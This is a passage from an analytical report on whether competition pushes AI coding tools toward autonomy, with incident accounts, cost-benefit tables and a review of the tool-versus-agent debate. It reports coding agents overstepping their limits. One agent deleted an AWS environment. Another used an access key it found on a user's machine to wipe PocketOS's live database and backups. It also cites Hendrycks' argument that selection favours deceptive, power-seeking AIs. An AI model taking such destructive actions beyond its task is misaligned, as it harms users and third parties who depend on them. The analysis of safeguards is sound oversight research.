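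The planning-only mode resembles a constrained assistant, but Replit added it to an agent product. Lemkin called the changes "good, important steps on a journey". There is no sign that the incident held Replit back. In the April 2026 poll, 27% of respondents reported using it, 22 percentage points more than in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey. Lovable, a similar product, also gained 22 points. However, different people answered the two surveys.

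Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to The Decoder, four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours and affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. Amazon attributes it to "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says no customer contacted the company about the outage.

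Both accounts could be accurate. A misconfigured role would let a person or an agent delete the environment, but the permissions alone don't explain why the agent used them that way. Gizmodo makes a similar point, that a person could have made the error but in this case an agent did.

The newspaper's sources also described a second outage, involving Q Developer. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, and later told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that engineers also blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, so agents may not be the main cause of Amazon's recent problems.

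Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems, but it kept backing agents. Gizmodo reports that the company had been steering its own staff towards Kiro over outside agents, and it later began replacing Q Developer with Kiro.

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. He says some of his customers cannot operate without the software.

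The database was on Railway, a hosting company. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account. The agent was working on something unrelated when it found, on the user's machine, an access key to everything in the customer's account. It used the key to send a single deletion command. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but commands sent directly to its servers took effect at once. The command also made the backups appear to be gone.

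Railway recovered the data within days and extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Tom's Hardware quotes a post he wrote after the recovery, in which he proposed working with Railway to improve its tools.

Other companies have changed their products to guard against such accidents. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a new version of Prisma, a tool that connects programs to databases. The new version has no command for resetting a database, and it verifies each step when a developer changes the database's structure. These safeguards work whichever agent the developer uses.

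People did not become more worried about agents overall, even though these incidents got plenty of attention. The share who strongly agreed that security was a barrier to using agents fell from 56% in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey to 44% in the April 2026 poll, and the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57% to 47%. The poll took place around the time of the PocketOS deletion, so it probably captured little of the reaction to that incident.

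### When the risk outweighs the savings

Whether a buyer should avoid agents depends on how much agents save, how often they cause damage, and how large the losses are. Suppose an agent saves $20 more per task than suggestions do, after subtracting the cost of each tool, but damages a live system in one task out of 10,000 where a developer using suggestions would not have. If each incident costs $200,000, the average loss is $20 per task, which cancels the savings. The agent is the better choice only if incidents cost less than that.

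At $100 an hour, Lemkin's 100 lost hours would be worth $10,000, a twentieth of the break-even point. A bank that could lose $1 million from one bad change would do better with an assistant that only suggests changes, if it had no other protection.

Backups and isolation change the result. Suppose frequent, tested backups cut the cost of an incident by 90% and add $1 to the cost of each task. Isolating the agent from live systems also costs $1 per task, and prevents nine out of ten incidents. The break-even loss is then:

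*L* = (*s* − *c*) / (*p* × *r*)

Here *s* is the agent's extra savings per task, *c* is the cost of protection per task and *p* is the chance of an incident per task. *L* is what an incident would cost without backups, and *r* is the share of that loss that backups can't recover.

| Protection | Savings after protection | Chance of an incident | Share of loss remaining | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
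| None | $20 | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | $200,000 |
| Backups | $19 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | $1.9 million |
| Isolation | $19 | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | $1.9 million |
| Both | $18 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | $18 million |

Together, the two protections cost $2 per task and raise the break-even point 90-fold, so the bank facing a $1 million loss should choose the agent.

The last row assumes that the two protections fail independently, but PocketOS shows that they may not. If an agent that gets past the isolation can also destroy the backups half the time, an average of 55% of the loss remains, and the break-even point falls from $18 million to about $3.3 million. It is therefore worth a lot to keep backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them.

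A rule like Amazon's peer review can be cheap if it applies only to tasks that need access to live systems. If a review costs $50 and one task in 20 needs that access, the rule costs an average of $2.50 per task. Reviewing every task would raise that to $50 and eliminate the savings from using the agent.

Real buyers don't know the chance of an incident. A company that has run 1,000 tasks without one can be 95% confident only that the chance is below about three in 1,000. At that rate, the unprotected agent would stop being worthwhile once an incident cost more than about $6,700. Keeping the agent away from live data is attractive partly because the buyer can do it without knowing how often the agent goes wrong.

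The calculation favours agents too much when a single loss could ruin the buyer. A small company that would go bankrupt after losing $200,000 should want more than $20 in savings to accept a one in 10,000 chance of that loss. Backups also can't retrieve leaked customer records or undo an injury, so close to 100% of the loss remains in those cases.

Suggestions do best when an agent saves little and its mistakes are irreversible. If most of the cost of software is in checking it, as may be true of an aircraft's control system, an agent that drafts code faster might save only $2 per task. If protecting against the agent's mistakes also costs $2, the saving is gone, and suggestions are the better choice however small the possible loss. Makers of such software are therefore the most likely to remain customers for constrained assistants, though this is inferred from the arithmetic, not from what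 they buy.

### Constrained products or restricted agents

Banks seem to prefer agents with tighter limits. JPMorgan, Barclays and Citi all have agents or are expanding their use, and JPMorgan's clearest change was to isolate them. Vendors are building for this demand. *GitHub Puts Guardrails on Copilot's Sandbox Inside JetBrains IDEs* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub added limits on Copilot's access to files, networks and stored passwords in JetBrains editors, and that administrators can check that the limits are in force. It also reports that large companies do a lot of their back-end programming in those editors.

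The best evidence on the other side is that Tabnine's completions have survived, as have Augment's on business plans, though contracts could explain this just as well. Stronger evidence would be a bank or hospital that could buy agents on acceptable data terms but paid only for suggestions. A company that used suggestions for its payment system and agents for everything else would also show that constrained tools are worth having, but it could get both from one Copilot subscription, so its choice would not keep a separate suggestion company in business.

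Replit's current design gives buyers an agent with much of the protection of a constrained assistant. The agent can freely change the development database but can only read the live one. It can no more change live data than a chat assistant could, and the developer still has an agent for the rest of the work.

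## Whether competition pushes products toward more autonomy

Coding tools have become more autonomous since 2025. Competition between vendors probably sped up the change, but improvements in AI models explain its timing at least as well. The product with the fewest restraints also doesn't always win. Of the products JetBrains tracked, Claude Code gained the most users in the first half of 2026, even though it still asked permission for more kinds of action by default than Cursor or Copilot did.

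### The argument before coding agents existed

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued for AI that only advises. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. A tool in his sense calculates which action would score highest on some measure and shows the result to a person, while an agent also carries out the action. Almost all software at the time could stop after the calculation, so Karnofsky expected that even a very powerful AI could run as a tool and would be extremely useful and far safer that way.

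Some people had told Karnofsky that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that such teams would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the right response was security measures to stop them. He didn't claim in that reply that tools would win the race.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI and statistics, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents outcompete tools for two reasons. First, people who approve every step slow the work down. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed, so the more the software improves, the more a company gains by removing the person. Second, acting makes a system better at thinking, because it can choose which data to examine, try things out and decide how long to spend on a problem. Branwen accepts that regulation or the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop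 the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

Coding shows where the two disagree. For a single action, such as taking a route or adding a line of code, it is easy to separate showing someone what to do from doing it for them. But an agent's hundredth action depends on the results of the first 99. The long agent session priced earlier made 100 calls to the model. If each call produced one step that took the developer 30 seconds to carry out and report back on, the developer would spend 50 minutes typing commands and copying results.

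Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, took a position between theirs. He proposed that separate AI services, each with a limited task, could provide even very advanced capabilities without one general agent. He accepted that competition pushes people to hand over fast decisions, as in missile guidance and financial trading. He saw little such pressure on long-range decisions, where quality matters more than speed. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options and let a person choose.

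Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects people to hand over much more to AI systems. He argues that natural selection applies to these systems because they vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread faster than others. He expects people to check an AI's work carefully at first, then drop the checks to save time after months or years without needing to correct it. Companies that kept checking would lose to those that stopped. He also argues that selection favours AIs that deceive people and seek power. Data on coding tools can test his predictions about checking and delegation, but usage and price data can't test his claim about deception. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues more briefly that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

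For coding tools, the argument needs five premises:

1. Agents get more done than constrained assistants for each hour of human attention.
2. Buyers can see that they do.
3. Buyers do not fully bear the cost of losing control, or do not take it fully into account.
4. Vendors that hold back on autonomy lose customers.
5. No group of buyers that prefers constrained assistants is large enough to keep separate products alive.

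### Output per hour of attention

Agents probably get more done per hour of their users' attention, judging by the student trial and the GitHub data described earlier. But colleagues spend more time on review, which offsets some of the time users save.

Branwen would answer by automating the review too, as the company with the doubling target largely did. Part of the agents' advantage then comes from fewer human checks, so the premise holds better for buyers who have already given up some control.

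Branwen also offers a short proof that agents can always match tools, because an agent that chooses not to act is a tool. The proof doesn't account for speed. A large model built for long tasks is too slow to make code suggestions, even if it never runs a command. The proof works better for whole products, since a vendor can put a small, fast suggestion model and an agent in the same editor, which then does everything a suggestion tool does and more, as GitHub and Cursor have both done.

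It is less certain that buyers can see the agents' advantage. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged even whether AI had sped them up. Companies can count commits, but on GitHub commits rose far more than releases did, so a manager who looked only at commits would overestimate the gain.

The competitive argument still holds despite this objection, because purchases depend on what buyers believe. But competition would then favor products that generate a lot of visible activity, whether or not they deliver more finished software. Hendrycks's account of how people relax their checks has the same problem. A team may go months without correcting an agent because the agent makes no mistakes, or because nobody has noticed yet that some of its code will be hard to change later.

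### Who pays for lost control

Buyers of coding agents suffer much of the harm when something goes wrong, so they have a reason to be careful. JPMorgan, for example, has isolated its agents.

But some of the losses fall on people who did not choose the agent. When PocketOS lost its database, the car rental businesses that relied on it suffered too. Suppose an agent saves its buyer $20 a task but, once in 10,000 tasks, causes $300,000 of damage, a third of which the buyer bears. The buyer loses an average of $10 a task, so the agent looks worthwhile to the buyer, but the total loss averages $30 a task, which is more than the agent saves.

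Buyers may also misjudge the losses they do bear. Incidents are too rare for most companies to measure, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. These facts support the premise, but autonomy could rise even if it were false. If agents save enough, a buyer who took every risk into account would still choose them. The premise matters more for whether greater autonomy is good for people other than the buyer.

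### Vendors that hold back

It is harder to show that vendors lose customers by limiting their products' autonomy. Augment gave no numbers for the falling use of its completions. Sourcegraph and Amp may have expected to lose customers eventually, but they dropped their constrained products before anyone could see whether that would happen.

Copilot and Cursor both added autonomy but still lost share in the JetBrains surveys. Claude Code's share more than doubled over roughly the first half of 2026, before Anthropic made auto mode the default. If customers had been choosing the product that required the fewest approvals, Claude Code should have been losing them.

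Claude Code's users could remove its restraints themselves, and by June most had loosened them at some point. They may have chosen the product for what it could do with the restraints loosened. If so, competition hurts products that can't work alone, but a vendor can start with cautious settings and still grow, as long as users can change them.

A separate constrained product would not need a very large market to survive. A company that needs $20 million a year and charges $10 a month would need about 167,000 subscribers. Notebookcheck's *GitHub Copilot drops flat-rate billing and developers are not pleased* reports that 4.7 million people were paying for Copilot in June 2026, so the company would need the equivalent of 3.5% of them. That many developers could plausibly be happy with suggestions alone.

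A rival to Copilot's $10 bundle would have to make noticeably better suggestions or offer something GitHub doesn't, such as a model that runs entirely on the customer's own machines. A constrained product may therefore have enough buyers, while a company that sells only that product may not survive. In that case the obstacle is the bundle, which would remain even if agents stopped improving.

### Other explanations for the same trend

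Autonomy could also have risen for reasons other than competition for customers. The explanations overlap, but each predicts something that the others don't.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Competition for customers | Vendors loosen their products soon after a rival does, and fastest where customers can easily leave |
| Better models | Autonomy jumps after model releases, even in tools with no outside customers |
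| Sellers earn more when customers use more tokens | Vendors push autonomy hardest on plans that charge by use |
| Prices below cost | Agent use falls once customers pay the full cost |
| Employers' mandates | Agent use rises where employers require it and hardly anywhere else |
| Bundling | Agents spread mainly among people who already subscribe for something else |

Better models are the best-supported explanation for the growth in autonomy. Truell writes that developers changed their habits slowly through the summer of 2025 and then quickly over the next few months, which he connects to the releases of Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3 and Composer 1.5. He doesn't give figures for each release, but Demirer and colleagues independently found that the gains of Claude Code's early adopters rose sharply after Opus 4.5. Autonomy also grew where no customer was involved, as developers at Amp and Cursor handed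 much of their own work to agents, although people who build agents for a living have other reasons to use them.

Better models make agents worth using, and competition may shorten the time before every vendor offers one. OpenAI and GitHub both released cloud agents in May 2025. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, and two months later Cursor made its own reviewing model the recommended default. The timing suggests competition, but companies with access to equally good models might have made the same decisions independently.

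Token revenue doesn't explain the early growth well. GitHub released agents when long sessions raised its costs but not its revenue. By spring 2026 it was advising users near their usage limits to cut their usage by planning first, choosing cheaper models for simple tasks and running fewer workflows in parallel. Anthropic's choices don't fit the explanation well either. It made auto mode the default on plans that customers mostly buy as fixed monthly subscriptions, but not for Enterprise customers, whose bills depend more on usage.

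More sellers now earn revenue from tokens, and they may still respond to that incentive. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he didn't want customers "token-maxxing", or using as many tokens as possible for little benefit. His statement is weak evidence, since a chief executive would probably say that anyway, but Microsoft has also begun selling Copilot Fusion, which divides work between models and which the company says can cut costs by up to 77%. A vendor that could keep its customers without trying would have little reason to sell them a way to spend less. Competition therefore also limits how far sellers can profit from wasteful autonomy.

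Employer mandates can't explain most of the trend, because agents also spread through public GitHub projects, where many contributors have no employer telling them what to use. Mandates probably do more to explain how heavily people use agents at particular companies, such as the one that told its developers to double their pull requests.

Bundling explains the decline of separate suggestion products better than it explains the rise of agents. Copilot had the most obvious bundle but lost share to Claude Code, which had no suggestion product to build on. However, Claude Code comes with Anthropic's general subscriptions, so many people could try it at no extra charge. Bundling can also make agents more widely available when users haven't asked for them, as when GitHub merged Copilot's web chat with its cloud agent.

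### After Copilot began metering agents

When Copilot moved to metered pricing on June 1, 2026, extra agent work became more expensive for many users, while the price of extra suggestions did not rise. If people had used agents mainly because GitHub was covering the cost, many should have gone back to suggestions. Microsoft's figures show no such shift overall, but light users could have gone back without changing the totals noticeably.

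Some people expected to cut back on AI. TechSpot reported that many developers were rethinking how, and how often, they relied on it. In August, Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, told companies to train their developers to consider completions and next-edit suggestions instead of chat for basic help, such as checking syntax. A company could follow this advice without changing its use of agents.

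The first results covered only one month of metering. Microsoft (2026) told investors on July 29 that Copilot's Business and Enterprise seats had continued to grow, that the new pricing had brought in significant revenue, and that Copilot revenue had "accelerated over 60% quarter-over-quarter". If that means revenue grew by 60%, and April and May matched the previous quarter's monthly average, June brought in about 2.8 times that average. At least some customers were evidently willing to pay for agent work beyond their allowance.

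Credit consumption from agentic features on GitHub more than doubled between the start of metering and late October, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Businesses' promotional credits had ended on September 1, so the summer's extra allowance alone doesn't explain the increase. The increase is good evidence that agent use as a whole didn't depend on prices below cost.

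However, credits measure spending, and spending can rise without more people using agents or using them more often:

- **Code reviews became more expensive.** On September 28, the default for Copilot's reviews changed to a level that costs six times as much. If reviews count as an agentic feature and had made up a fifth of credits, that change alone would have doubled the total.
- **Heavy users count for more.** If Copilot's credits are as concentrated as Cursor's tokens, the top tenth of users account for about two-thirds of them. That group could triple its use while everyone else gave up agents, and the total would still double.
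- **GitHub admitted new customers.** It reopened sign-ups for some businesses in September, which would have raised the total even if existing customers were using agents less.

Nadella's prepared remarks on the two calls didn't include a figure for suggestions. He also spoke about growth in business seats but not about individual subscribers, who pay their own bills and might be more likely to cut back.

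GitHub could use its own records to test whether metering pushed people back to suggestions. Under its transition rules, annual Pro and Pro+ subscribers kept paying by the request after June 1, while monthly subscribers moved to credits. If metering had this effect, monthly subscribers should have started to accept more suggestions and run fewer agent sessions than annual subscribers did in the same weeks. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because GitHub made the annual plans less generous too. Annual subscribers may also be keener users, so the test should compare the change in each group's use rather than its initial level.

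### OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor

SpaceX, which also owns the AI company xAI and its Grok models, bought Cursor in 2026 for roughly $60 billion, according to Hart's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026). On August 28, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor. It proposed November 12 as the shutoff date, the longest notice the contract allowed, but decided not to supply any new models in the meantime, including Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It accuses Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking an earlier contract and notes that Elon Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

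The decision was not about how autonomous Cursor's product was, which makes it useful as a test of competition. A developer who relied on an OpenAI model in Cursor had several choices:

- switch to Claude or Grok within Cursor
- keep using supported OpenAI models by paying OpenAI directly for access, which IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) says is still possible
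- move to OpenAI's own agent, Codex
- use Tab for more of the work

Only the last would be a return to a constrained tool. In the others, the developer would still be using an agent. Any change in Cursor's share after November 12 would therefore mainly show how easily customers move between agents, and would be weak evidence about whether agents beat suggestions.

The effect is also likely to be too small for surveys to detect. Hart quotes Truell as saying that OpenAI's models accounted for 5% of Cursor's AI traffic. Truell has a reason to play down the loss, and the share of users affected may differ from the share of traffic. But about 12% of professional developers used Cursor at work in mid-2026, so if 5% of them were affected, that would be about 0.6% of all professional developers. Two surveys as large as JetBrains' could differ by that much by chance.

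The episode is better evidence of what vendors compete over. IDC argues that OpenAI was willing to give up revenue from Cursor to control how its strongest models reach developers, and that vendors increasingly compete on the combination of a model and the program around it. Anthropic still supplies Cursor, but it restricted access to its models for Windsurf, another AI code editor, when OpenAI tried to buy that company. Codex, Claude Code, and Cursor with Grok are all such combinations, and all are agents. If a few model makers control which products can compete, autonomy may rise because those companies chose to build agents, even if customers would have supported a wider range of products.

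Suggestion tools are less exposed to this kind of dispute. JetBrains and GitHub trained their own small completion models, so a rival can't switch them off by ending a contract. This gives a constrained product one advantage over an agent that depends on someone else's model, but it doesn't help the product match the agent's capabilities.

### How far the coding evidence reaches

There is strong evidence that average autonomy has risen. Surveys show far more people using agents, and vendors have loosened their defaults. Microsoft reports that agents now open more than a third of all pull requests on GitHub, after the number they open rose sixfold in six months. If people opened about as many as before, the agents' share was about 8% six months earlier. The rise is uneven. By early 2026, some people were letting Claude Code work for longer without stepping in, but the typical exchange was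 still short.

The evidence that competition caused the rise in autonomy is weaker, because better models would have produced much the same pattern. Tools that companies build for their own staff could help separate the two explanations. MUFG's employees, for example, can't switch to another vendor if the bank's alternative to Claude Code asks for too many approvals. If such tools became more autonomous as fast as commercial ones, competition between vendors probably wasn't needed. If they lagged by a year, competition may have brought the change forward by about that much. The test is imperfect, since a bank can copy commercial products and has rivals of its own.

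Evidence from coding can't show that competition would reliably raise autonomy in other markets, because mistakes in code are unusually easy to find and reverse. An agent can run a project's tests in seconds, and version control (software that records every change to a project's files) lets a developer restore an earlier version. Many users can also read the agent's output and judge it for themselves. An agent that drafts a contract has no test suite to run. If it saves $20 of drafting time but a lawyer who charges $200 an hour must spend 15 minutes checking the result, the check costs $50 and the agent isn't worth using. The agent would be worth using if a reliable automatic check cost $1.

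There is a similar difference within coding. Vendors removed approval prompts mainly for work inside a project or a sandbox, where mistakes are easy to reverse. After agents damaged live systems, the companies involved added safeguards. Hendrycks expects checks to steadily disappear, while Drexler expects the pressure to hand over decisions to depend on how much speed helps and how much harm errors do. The vendors' behavior is closer to Drexler's expectation. The way people treat plans also fits his account. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual actions, so they have handed over the small, fast decisions and kept more of the larger ones.

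Other fields may become more like coding as AI gets better at checking work. A reviewing model could compare a contract with the client's instructions for a few cents, and if it were reliable enough, the lawyer would no longer need to spend 15 minutes checking it. But where mistakes can't be undone, as with sending a letter or giving a dose of medicine, an automated check has to be very good before it can replace a person.

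Early evidence from office software is mixed. Microsoft says the number of tasks its general Copilot automates has nearly doubled since July. But its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects customers outside coding to adopt metered pricing more slowly, Millward reports. In November, after resellers complained, the company again postponed turning on metered pricing by default for new small-business subscriptions, this time to early 2027 (Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*). Vendors may therefore find it harder to recover the cost of long agent sessions in offices than they did in coding, and so have less reason to encourage such sessions.

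A better test would follow two kinds of office work, such as analysing spreadsheets and sending payments, where several vendors sell agents built on similar models but mistakes are easier to reverse in one than in the other. If competition reliably raises autonomy, vendors should drop approval steps from both as they try to win customers. If the difficulty of reversing mistakes matters more, they should drop approval steps from spreadsheet analysis but keep them for payments, even where they compete just as hard.
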